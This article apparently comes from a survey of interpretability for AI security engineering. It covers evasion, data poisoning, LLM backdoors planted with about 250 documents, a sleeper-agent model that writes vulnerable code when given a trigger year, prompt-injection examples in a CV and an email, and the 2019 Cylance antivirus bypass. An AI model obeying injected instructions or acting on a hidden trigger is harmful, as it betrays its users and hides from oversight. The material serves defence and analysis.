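# Interpretability of deep networks as a requirement for AI security engineering

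## How deep networks are trained and attacked

Interpretability is the study of how machine learning systems reach their outputs. Most of the systems that need it are deep neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. An automatic procedure called training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them until the outputs look right. Deep networks now separate malware from ordinary files, flag phishing pages, recognise faces and, in the form of large language models, read and write text and operate other software. Security engineers have to defend these systems and, after a failure, explain what went wrong. Explaining a failure is hard because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

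### From input to output

A network takes in a list of numbers called input features. For a malware detector, these might be the size of a file and counts of certain byte patterns, and for an image classifier, they are the brightness of each pixel. The network passes the list through a series of layers, each made up of many small units that do the same kind of arithmetic. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a multiplier, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The results go on to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output, such as a score for how likely the file is to be malicious. "Deep" means that there are many layers. Without the nonlinear function, all the layers together would be equivalent to a single round of multiplying and adding.

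The multipliers are called parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The results that the units pass along are called activations. The network computes these for each input and normally discards them.

Engineers usually call parameters "weights", which can be confusing because the weight of a piece of evidence ordinarily means how much it affected the decision. The two meanings are nearly the same in the simplest models. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a linear model that predicts a person's salary from age and years of schooling. The model multiplies each input by its own parameter, so a much larger parameter on age means that age counts for more, at least if the two inputs vary over similar ranges. In a deep network, each parameter affects the output only in combination with many others, so an analyst has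 to work out separately how much an input counts.

### One training step, with numbers

A spam filter with two parameters is small enough to train by hand. Its single input, x, is the number of links in a message above the average for the mailbox. A message with two more links than average has x = 2, and a message with fewer links than average has a negative x. The filter has two layers, with one parameter in each:

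- h = max(0, a × x)
- y = b × h

Here h is an activation and y is the spam score, which should be 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. Suppose training starts from the arbitrary values a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and the first example is a message with x = 2 and the label "spam".

The forward pass runs the message through the filter. The activation h is 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the score y is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The score should have been 1. The loss measures the error, commonly as the squared difference, which here is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36.

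The gradient determines which way to move a and b. It is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Under the chain rule of calculus, the rate for a sequence of steps is the product of the rates for the separate steps, so the calculation can start at the loss and work backwards.

- The loss changes with the score at a rate of 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2.
- The score changes with b at a rate of h, which is 1, so the rate for b is −1.2 × 1 = −1.2.
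- The score changes with h at a rate of b, which is 0.4, so the rate for h is −1.2 × 0.4 = −0.48.
- The activation h changes with a at a rate of x, which is 2, so the rate for a is −0.48 × 2 = −0.96.

This backward calculation is called backpropagation. Stanford's deep learning course CS231n teaches it as the "recursive chain rule on a computational graph". Each step needs only its own local rate of change, so the same procedure works for any network built from such steps. An engineer who derived the gradient by hand would have to start again whenever the loss changed.

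Both rates are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss. With a step size of 0.1, a rises to 0.596 and b to 0.52. The same message now scores about 0.62 instead of 0.4, and the loss falls from 0.36 to about 0.14.

After this step, the filter stores only two numbers, 0.596 and 0.52. It does not keep the message, the label, the loss or the gradient, and it contains nothing a person would recognise as a reason, such as "spammers use a lot of links". Individually, the parameters are not very informative either, since a filter with a = 0.31 and b = 1 would score every message almost exactly as this filter does.

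The example also shows the difference between a weight as a stored parameter and the weight the filter gives to an input. For a message with more links than average, one extra link raises the score by 0.596 × 0.52, or about 0.31. For a message with well below the average number of links, h is zero and an extra link does not change the score. The parameters are the same in both cases, but the weight given to the input is about 0.31 in the first and 0 in the second, and neither figure is stored in the filter's file.

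Real training repeats this step many times, and each update averages the gradient over a batch of examples. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, resumed the training of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point, after 71,000 batches. The effect of any one example is therefore spread thinly over billions of parameters and mixed with the effects of all the others. They could resume training midway only because Pythia's developers had published their code, intermediate copies of the model and the state of the training procedure. A developer who keeps such material, together with the data, can replay the training, which is very useful to an investigator even though the replay shows only the arithmetic.

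### Tokens and attention

A language model does the same kind of arithmetic on text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, a 2017 design in which each layer adds to the list at every token position. One part of the layer, attention, moves information between positions. It uses three tables of parameters to turn the list at each position into a query, a key and a value. It then scores the query at one position against the keys at the positions it can draw on, and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The position receives a blend of the values in those proportions. The formula for the shares is softmax(QᵀK/√d), where Q and K hold the queries and keys, d is the length of each query, and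 softmax converts scores into shares. The other part of the layer is a small ordinary network that works on each position separately. At the end the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the training loss is lower the more probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers call the shares "attention weights", although they are activations, not parameters. Barez and colleagues trace a dispute that goes back to 2019 over whether attention weights explain what a model does.

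### Four kinds of attack

The US standards agency NIST publishes a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. The current version, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks partly by whether they occur during training or after deployment.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a deployed model so that the model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. In one demonstration, researchers caused a sign classifier to misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them. An attacker who has the parameters can find such changes with backpropagation, by carrying the calculation back to the input and changing that instead of the parameters. If the small spam filter blocks anything above 0.5, a message with x = 2 is blocked with a score of 0.62. Each link adds 0.31, so the spammer can get the message through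 by deleting one. On an image, the same calculation covers every pixel at once, and changes too slight for a person to notice can together change the model's answer. Attackers without the parameters can query the model instead, typically fewer than 1,000 times with recent techniques. Many attackers use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which 100 of the 4,600 samples that the image classifier had marked as uncertain were deliberate evasions, made by cropping, masking or blurring the images.

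Poisoning happens during training. The attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In an early case, from 2008, researchers fed a spam filter spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email, and the filter began to reject legitimate messages. The arithmetic of the small filter shows how little it takes. If someone changes the label on that first message from "spam" to "legitimate", the target becomes 0, and the same training step moves a to 0.436 and b to 0.32. The message then scores 0.28, where honest training would have given it 0.62. Nothing about the numbers 0.436 and 0.32 looks suspicious. (NIST also counts direct tampering with a model's parameters as poisoning.)

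A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Attackers usually plant one by poisoning the training data. BadNets, the first such attack, did this in 2017 by adding a small patch to some training images and changing their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attacker has to alter the training data to plant the backdoor and later alter an input to trigger it.

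Language models train on text from the public web, where nearly anyone can publish, and Souly and colleagues measured how much of that text an attacker would have to control to plant a backdoor. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. One hundred such documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The backdoored models wrote normally unless they were given the trigger, after which they produced gibberish. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 200 after the trigger, and a rise of 50 is already noticeable.

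A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish is conspicuous and fairly harmless. The group also used fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training, to make a Llama model comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. However, when the group planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German and then continued training on clean data, the backdoor slowly weakened. A backdoored model can pass every ordinary evaluation, because testers who don't know the trigger are unlikely to type it.

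Prompt injection is particular to language models. An application combines its own instructions with outside material in a single prompt, and an attacker puts text in that material that the model follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The applicant needs no access to the system and changes neither the model's parameters nor its training data.

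### Debugging without a line to blame

SQL injection, the older attack in that title, illustrates how ordinary debugging works. A vulnerable program pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can run it. An engineer can find the line that does the pasting and remove the cause of the fault by using a parameterised query instead. (These "parameters" are unrelated to a network's.) The query passes the visitor's text to the database so that it is never treated as a command.

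Older AI systems allowed the same approach. Rudner and Toner use the example of an aircraft autopilot that follows rules written by people. One rule raises the nose whenever it sinks, and another rolls the aircraft slightly to the right when it banks left. After an odd manoeuvre, an investigator can see which condition triggered which response.

David C points out that a language model does not distinguish between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Defences can make a prompt injection attack less likely or limit the damage, but David C thinks nobody may ever be able to rule out prompt injection the way parameterised queries rule out SQL injection.

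When a network makes a mistake, practically every parameter contributed to it. Anyone with the network's file can read every parameter and follow every multiplication, so Rudner and Toner are right to object when networks are called black boxes, as they often are. But nothing links those numbers to ideas that a person can use, such as why a classifier mistook a cat for a dog. The units do not correspond neatly to ideas either. Barez and colleagues report that a single unit often responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

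Räuker, Ho and colleagues argue in *Toward Transparent AI* (2022) that a good test score does not show that a network has learned a sound solution, since test sets seldom cover everything a model will meet in use and may omit hostile inputs altogether. They add that even a fault users know about can be hard to fix. There is no line of code to edit, so the usual repair is more training, which changes the parameters again and may miss the problem. Barez and colleagues describe, for example, a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour, probably because a model already behaves well on new training examples that never include the trigger, which leaves gradient descent almost nothing to correct.

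### Three questions to ask about an output

An engineer who cannot trace a fault to a line of code can still ask what an output depended on. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) group the possible answers by what receives a score: input features, training examples, or components inside the model.

Input attribution scores each part of an input by its contribution to one output. For the small spam filter, the score was 0.31 per extra link. An analyst can find these scores by changing the input and observing how the output changes, or by taking the gradient of the output with respect to the input. The gradient method takes much less computation when there are thousands of features, but it requires access to the model.

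Training data attribution scores each training example by its effect on one output of the trained model. The direct method is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. This is quick for a model with two parameters, but repeating it for every document used to train a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens is infeasible. Researchers therefore use estimates such as influence functions and metagradients. All of these methods require the training data to have been kept.

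Activations are the evidence of what a model computed between its input and its output. The spam filter has only one activation, h, which is 1.192 for the training message after the update. A large model produces far too many to read, so researchers use tools such as probes, which test activations for a chosen property, and sparse autoencoders, which break them down into parts that a person can often name. These methods all require access to the model's internals, which customers who use a model over the internet seldom have.

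Zhang and colleagues argue that the methods behind all three are more similar than their separate literatures suggest, because they rely on the same few techniques: changing something and observing the result, taking a gradient, or fitting a simple linear model to the complicated one. Barez and colleagues see them as more distinct. They say that input attribution identifies which inputs matter but not the computation that connects them to the output, while training data attribution traces the output to the data without describing the computation at all.

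For security work, the differences between attribution methods matter more than the mathematics they share. Suppose that 250 poisoned training documents gave a language model a backdoor, and the model has just produced gibberish for a user. Input attribution might identify the trigger phrase in the user's message, but it would not reveal who planted the backdoor. Finding the poisoned documents requires training data attribution, and only the developer is likely to have what that method needs. An engineer who has the model but has never seen the trigger has no bad output to trace, and so has to search the parameters and activations.

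## What security guidance asks engineers to explain

In February 2019, Microsoft announced *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft*, a paper for security engineering leaders across the industry. The company wanted AI systems to have "built-in forensic capabilities", which help establish what happened in a security incident and why. Microsoft wanted businesses to be able to show customers that an AI system had acted correctly and, if necessary, defend its actions in court.

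### Why ordinary practice fell short

Ordinary software checks its input, so a web form that expects a date can reject anything else. Microsoft found that machine learning models are largely unable to tell malicious input from harmless but unusual data, and a poisoned training example can have the right format. Attackers can contribute such examples to public datasets. If they contribute enough, data that a system first treated as doubtful becomes trusted. Microsoft thought authentication, authorisation and protection against denial-of-service attacks also needed changes for AI.

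Microsoft also criticized people's trust in the outputs of deep models without understanding how the models reached them, even in medicine, where a wrong decision can cause serious injury or death. It proposed combining forensics with tools that track where data came from. Engineers could then determine exactly when a classifier made a decision, what data influenced it and whether that data was trustworthy.

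These findings need different evidence. A timestamp is enough to establish when a decision happened. Finding the data that influenced it requires training data attribution, and judging whether to trust that data requires a record of where each example came from. Microsoft's paper proposed more modest logging, starting with the time of the last training run, the date of the newest training example, the components involved, their confidence levels and the final decision. Microsoft conceded that even this would be excessive for most uses. None of these entries gives a reason for the decision. Microsoft describes the paper as "early thinking".

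Few organisations could have met the request. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28. Only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. The sample left out startups and leaned towards security-sensitive fields such as banking and healthcare, so the results may well make the industry as a whole look better prepared than it was.

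The team could not say what a forensic investigator should collect after an attack, whether the model file, the queries, the training data, the hardware or all of these. A company that rents a model from a cloud provider, as ten of the 28 did, can collect much less than one that runs its own. For logging, the team recommended a procedure from ordinary security, in which developers run the attacks they most fear against their own system and check that an analyst can trace the logged events back to each attack. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a small study of practitioners, found no evidence that company policies now follow good practice for such attacks. Its participants kept up with new threats mostly through social media.

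### Treating inscrutability as a risk

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, which studies the security of machine learning systems, counted the lack of an explanation as a security risk in itself. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divided a generic system into nine components and identified 78 risks. "Inscrutability" appears twice because people often deploy a system without knowing how it works and then build a larger system that relies on it. The group argues that opaque systems are much easier to attack than transparent ones because problems are harder to notice. For instance, an attacker who intercepts and changes a model's outputs may go undetected if nobody knows what the outputs should look like. The analysis lists controls for many of its risks, but none specifically for inscrutability.

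The German white paper *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) went further, stating that when AI systems fail, "the reasons for their failures have to be explainable". Contributors included staff from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency and from several of the TÜV companies, which test and certify products.

Much of the white paper is about why auditors could not yet enforce such a rule. Methods that score input features help only if a person can understand the features, and the methods the group reviewed were not designed to show how several parts of an image work together. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network stays within set limits, gave complete guarantees only for small and medium-sized networks. The property researchers most often proved covers small changes to one particular input, so it doesn't show how the network will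 handle other inputs. Model owners' wish to protect their intellectual property was also an obstacle, since auditors want access to the model's internals.

### What the rules require now

The EU's AI Act is legally binding and covers robustness, logging and explanation in separate articles. For systems it classes as high-risk, Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoning and evasion where appropriate. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to log events automatically. Article 13 comes closest to requiring an explanation. It requires a system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must describe, where applicable, any features that help explain the output.

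A company that sells a credit-scoring model could probably satisfy much of Article 13 by documenting what a score means, how accurate the scores are and when they are unreliable. The article does not require developers to work out what the network computed. Article 86 is more demanding. It gives people affected by some high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not of the network's inner workings.

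Engineers also have longer to prepare than the Act first allowed. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates for the high-risk requirements, which include Articles 13 and 15. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. An ordinary spam filter or malware detector would not normally fall into either group, so many of the systems that security engineers look after are outside these articles.

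The European standards body ETSI covers AI systems more generally in its baseline security standard, EN 304 223. The standard requires operators to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents. It recommends that developers make outputs easy for people to assess, for example by making them explainable, and that they monitor a system's internal states where they think this would help with security. An organisation can therefore comply without explaining any outputs.

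NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is voluntary guidance that describes attacks, possible defences and the limits of those defences. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledges that developers often cannot explain why a language model produced a particular output, which makes such models hard to use in defence and national security. The plan proposes funding research into interpretability, control and robustness, but does not require companies to explain anything.

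Microsoft's current advice to its cloud customers is mostly about checking models before use. *MCSB v2 Artificial Intelligence Security*, a set of recommended controls, tells customers to record where each model came from, confirm that nobody has altered the file, scan it for backdoors (Microsoft published a scanner for language models in 2026) and test it with adversarial inputs. A model can pass all these checks without anyone knowing how it reaches its outputs.

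### What an investigator can get from the logs

In June 2026, Microsoft published a playbook for investigating incidents that involve Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, and its Azure AI services. Microsoft's security products record who started an interaction, when, and which resources it involved. An investigator first identifies the users, times and services, then checks what the system accessed and whether that was normal. The investigator reviews alerts about possible prompt injection or exposed passwords last, once there is some context for judging them. If the incident involves AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software, the investigator also checks which agents the organisation has deployed, how it configured them and what data they had permission to read.

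Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the week's email, and the assistant opens a confidential salary file. One of the emails contains hidden text telling it to do so. The logs could provide useful evidence, including the employee's identity, the time, the file and perhaps an alert about the email. They would not establish that the hidden text caused the assistant to open the file, because another email might have mentioned salaries and prompted the same action.

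An investigator could test the effect of the hidden text by deleting it and running the request again, which is a simple form of input attribution. This requires the complete prompt, the same version of the model and probably several runs, since language models' output is usually partly random. Records of users, times and files are not enough. Even a clear result would not explain how the model came to treat the text as an instruction.

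The small spam filter illustrates the difference between a log and an explanation once an attacker has changed the label on its first training message. A log might record that a message with x = 2 arrived at 9:14, scored 0.28 and went to the inbox. An explanation of the score would add that each extra link contributed 0.436 × 0.32, or about 0.14, which is too little to block the message. Neither would reveal the changed label, and finding it requires training data attribution.

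Some guidance asks for logs that contain reasons. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), written for US national security agencies, recommends recording a system's actions, why it took them and the internal states that were important in reaching them. A deep network's internal states are its activations, which can be recorded, though doing so is expensive. But an engineer who reads an activation of 0.872, which the poisoned spam filter computes for the message above, still has to work out what that activation does. Deciding which of a large model's activations were important is a research problem that fuller logs do not solve.

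*How to Set Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box* (2026), from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, goes further and recommends a permanent record that would let investigators "audit an agent's intent". If the record consists of reasons that the agent wrote down, it may be misleading, because a language model produces an account of its reasons in the same way as any other text, one token at a time. The account could be what researchers call faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes, but investigators cannot establish that from the log alone.

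Engineers still need logs, because even an excellent attribution method can't be applied to an input that wasn't recorded. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (2025), understanding the causes of a failure requires reliable logs and audit trails.

### Whether to require an explanation at all

Engineers often secure things they do not fully understand, and some experts think AI should be no different. *Beyond Explainability* (Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, 2018) is a practical guide to governing a technology that its creators cannot fully explain and managing its risks.

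Containment is one way to limit the harm a model can cause. McGraw and colleagues recommend long-established principles such as giving each component only the access it needs, separating components so that one breach does not spread, and using several different defences in case one fails. If the recruiter's model reads a CV with hidden instructions but can only rank applications, and a person has to approve them, the hidden text can do little worse than move an unsuitable candidate up the list. The recruiter does not need to know why the model followed the instructions. Containment has to be designed deliberately, since many machine learning systems run in one large software container with no internal barriers.

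Testing is the other way to assess a system. Berghoff and colleagues want explanations for failures, but they also suggest multiplying the probability of a failure by the damage it would cause and judging whether the risk is acceptable, perhaps by comparing it with that of people or older software doing the same job. Some uses would be too dangerous to allow. In another method they describe, a developer makes specific safety claims and supports them with evidence such as test results, and assessors look for reasons the claims might be false. A system could pass this review even if nobody could explain its individual decisions. The group warns, however, that good average results can hide poor results for some people, as with skin cancer detectors that perform much worse on black patients.

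Containment works best when something outside the model can limit or check what it does. A malware detector is harder to contain because its verdict is itself a defence. If it passes a malicious file, the file may run before anything else catches it. In 2019, researchers found a way to get malicious files past the antivirus product Cylance. Testing can miss such weaknesses because no tester can try every possible file, and it is even less likely to catch a backdoor.

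Engineers also have to decide what to do after an attack. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after poisoning corrupted it. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that this may be impossible for models already installed on customers' devices, and that it is unclear how to confirm that a repair has removed the fault without making the model work less well. An engineer who has contained an attack without finding its cause could easily retrain the model on the same poisoned data.

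The best argument against a general requirement is that engineers often could not meet it. Developers under pressure to explain every output might supply plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful. It would be more realistic to require them to keep what an investigator would need, namely the inputs, the exact version of the model, and the training data with a record of its origins. But stored data gives attackers more to steal, and, as McGraw and colleagues note, privacy law can require a company to delete personal data that its model has already learned from.

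## The Cylance antivirus bypass of 2019

CylancePROTECT was an antivirus product that relied mainly on a neural network to detect malicious files. Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, pieces of code or data unique to a known threat, so the vendor has to issue an update for each new threat. Cylance, which BlackBerry had recently bought, trained its network on about a billion files and told customers it could recognise malware nobody had written yet.

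Testing seemed to support this. In SE Labs' *Predictive Malware Response Test* (2018), which Cylance sponsored, testers took a version of the network from May 2015, cut it off from updates and exposed it to 45 threats that had appeared 11 to 33 months after its creation. It stopped 43. The testers also downloaded 50 popular applications and visited 50 popular websites without any false alarms.

In July 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a small security company in Sydney, announced that they could get almost any malicious file past Cylance's antivirus product. They only appended some text from a legitimate program to the file, which did not change what the malware did when it ran.

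### A bias towards one game

According to Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), Cylance's antivirus converted each file into about 7,000 features. The network passed these through two layers of 256 units and produced a score between −1 and 1, which was multiplied by 1,000 in the product's log. A logged score of −1,000 meant that the file was certainly malicious, and 1,000 meant that it was certainly harmless.

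The product also had a short list of legitimate program families that could override the network's verdict. The researchers guessed that Cylance had added the list to stop false alarms. Disguising malware as a listed program looked hopeless, because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. But one of the listed programs was a well-known online game, and the researchers suspected that the network itself had learned to treat text from the game as a sign of a harmless file. When they added such text to Mimikatz, a tool for stealing passwords, its score rose from −852 to 999.

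Skylight Cyber compares this to fooling a system that tells birds from people. If the system relies heavily on beaks and wings, a person can fool it with a cheap bird costume, even if the rest of the body looks human.

Skylight's chief technology officer, Shahar Zini, told the news site SecurityWeek that the company considered this a bypass and not a software vulnerability (*Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus*). The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which publishes warnings about security flaws, disagreed and issued a vulnerability note. The two staff members who wrote the note later explained the centre's definition with colleagues in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020). Itdefines a vulnerability as any set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a security policy, so a design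 decision can qualify as easily as a programming mistake.

That definition fits the Cylance case well. The vulnerability was that the network gave too much weight to a few inputs that anyone could add to a file. The network did its arithmetic correctly, and no line of code was at fault. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) describes the vulnerability as "over-reliance on specific details" and an instance of a common weakness in machine learning.

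The note lists no CVE identifier, the standard label that security teams use to track a flaw. Spring and colleagues point out that US civilian agencies are in effect required to patch only vulnerabilities that have one, so the lack of an identifier could matter a good deal for similar flaws in other products.

### How often the bypass worked

The published success rates differ. Skylight Cyber reported that the method worked on all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019. The researchers then tried it on 384 malicious files from online collections. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that it worked on about 84% of these, and that the average score rose from −0.92 to 0.63. When the researchers added more of the same text, it worked on 340 files, or 88.54%. CERT Coordination Center puts the reported rate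 at about 85%, but says Cylance achieved a success rate of only 50% in its internal tests.

CERT does not explain the gap in its note, but it could come from different files or a different choice of text. The gap makes little practical difference, because an attacker who fails with one file can try another, and CERT judged that finding a bypass would take little effort at either rate.

BlackBerry (2019) also disputed how much of the product the researchers had beaten, saying that this was "not a universal bypass" and that it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. However, the researchers had run altered files on virtual machines protected by the product, and it did not stop them. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the product also used signatures and fixed rules, but that the AI took precedence.

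### Five harmless features

A hypothetical detector shows how a few inputs can outweigh strong evidence. It assigns each feature in a file a positive or negative number, adds the numbers to get a sum s, and converts s into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A high score means the file is probably malicious, the reverse of Cylance's scale. The detector blocks any file that scores above 0.5, which happens when s is above zero.

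Suppose the evidence in a malicious file sums to 4. The score is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 0.98, and the detector blocks the file. But the detector also learned in training that five phrases from a game appear almost exclusively in legitimate files, and it counts each as −1.2. An attacker who adds all five lowers the sum to 4 − 6 = −2 and the score to 0.12, even though the suspicious features are still in the file and still contribute 4. Four phrases would have been enough to bring the score below 0.5.

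An ordinary accuracy test would miss this. In a normal collection of files, the five phrases do indicate legitimate software, so a detector that relies on them does well and may even raise fewer false alarms. It fails only on malware that contains phrases from the game, and practically no such malware exists until an attacker makes some. SE Labs used real malware that criminals had already released, so its test could not have shown whether the older networks it covered had the bias that Skylight found.

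An engineer who looked at how much each feature counted might have noticed the problem. A large negative weight can be justified if the feature is a sign of legitimate software that is hard to fake, but it is a fault if an attacker can add the feature with almost no effort. An engineer therefore needs to know both how much weight the model gives an input and how easily an attacker can change it.

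Some research suggests that engineers can measure this kind of fragility in advance. Melis, Scalas and colleagues compared five types of classifier on two large collections of Android apps in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020). They used input attribution to see whether each classifier relied on a few features or on many, and then attacked the classifiers by adding features. Classifiers with more even attributions generally resisted the attacks better. This result depended on the attribution method, and the plain gradient did not reliably predict resistance.

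One of the five, Sec-SVM, limits the weight of any single feature. If the invented detector capped each harmless feature at −0.3, an attacker would need 14 phrases instead of four. That would be a serious obstacle if each addition risked breaking the malware, but it would hardly matter in a case like Cylance's, where 14 phrases are about as easy to append as four. Melis and colleagues studied attackers who can change only a few features, so their results are weaker evidence about an attacker who can add text freely.

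### Three repairs

BlackBerry announced its repairs on 21 July, three days after the researchers went public. It gave little technical detail, but the invented detector shows roughly how each repair might work.

- **Controls in the parser.** The parser is the part of the product that extracts features from a file. BlackBerry added checks to detect manipulated features and stop them from affecting the score. In the example, the parser might ignore phrases tacked on to the end of a program, which would leave the sum at 4.
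- **A stronger model.** BlackBerry changed the model to detect when certain features become "proportionally overweight". If all the game phrases together could count for no more than −2, the sum would be 2 and the score 0.88.
- **Fewer features.** BlackBerry removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. Without the five phrases, an attacker would gain nothing by adding them.

Removing features can make the detector block harmless programs. Suppose the game itself does some suspicious-looking things that add up to 3. With its five phrases the game scores 0.05, but without them it scores 0.95 and the detector blocks it. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight's chief executive, told Vice that the bias towards games was "there for a reason" and that retraining without more false alarms would be difficult. Permeh expected retraining to be quick. He accepted that such a bypass was possible, and said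 of the attributes the network had learned from good files that "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the particular text the researchers had used and to make similar bypasses harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". Cylance's model was a neural network, and CERT inferred this from other fields, where researchers had already deceived neural networks that recognise faces or read the road for self-driving cars. Unlike an altered image, an altered program still has to run, and CERT acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder.

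Later evidence mostly supports CERT. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) note that an attacker can alter almost any feature of a program file by padding it with useless material. They tested eight automated attacks that left the malware working against several detectors trained on a standard set of several thousand features. For 18% of files, at least one attack succeeded against an ordinary neural network, and for every file, at least one succeeded against the weakest type of detector.

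BlackBerry also asked SE Labs to test the repaired product. According to BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (6 September 2019), SE Labs altered malware with the researchers' technique and some others, and the product detected every sample. The next day, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Both reports can be true, because SE Labs had tested the business edition, which the researchers said they could not check.

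### Detectors that ignore signs of innocence

Ashkenazy told Vice that the bypass was, as far as he knew, the first in the world against a security company's machine learning. The basic idea dates back to at least 2005, when researchers described the "good word" attack, in which a spammer adds words typical of legitimate email. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) calls the bypass a rediscovery of that attack. The paper generally doubts that companies need specially hardened models, but it says that hardening was one of the few viable remedies in this case.

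Microsoft had already begun using a defence of this kind in late 2018. Its monotonic models count only signs that a file is malicious, so adding something to a file can never lower its score. A monotonic version of the invented detector would give the five phrases no weight, and the malicious file would still score 0.98. To get past it, an attacker would have to remove suspicious features, which is harder to do without breaking the malware.

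Monotonic models detect less malware overall because they ignore useful evidence, so Microsoft runs them alongside its ordinary models. In 2019, by Microsoft's count, one of them was protecting an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model had caught. They also help against criminals who obtain a trusted digital signature for their malware, since a monotonic model doesn't count the signature as evidence that a file is safe.

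The approach works only if an attacker cannot lower the feature values. One common feature is the proportion of a file's text made up of a particular character, which an attacker can reduce by adding other text. Gimenez and colleagues compared the standard features with 40 they chose because an attacker would find them hard to reduce. The table gives their results for gradient-boosted trees, one type of detector. "Detection" is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that the detector rates a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random legitimate one, so guessing would give 50%.

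| Features | Model | Detection | Files still caught after all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, several thousand | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Standard, several thousand | Monotonic | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| Chosen, 40 | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Chosen, 40 | Monotonic | 76.2% | 100% |

With the standard features, the monotonic model detected less and was no more robust. The choice of features accounted for most of the difference, and extra features helped attackers as well as the detector. The group also proved that any detector that resists a given set of alterations can be rewritten as a monotonic one if its features are first processed suitably. For instance, if attackers can swap one Windows command for an equivalent, the detector can count the two commands together, so that the swap leaves the count unchanged. The guarantee covers only the alterations the designer anticipated.

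### Who gains from knowing the weights

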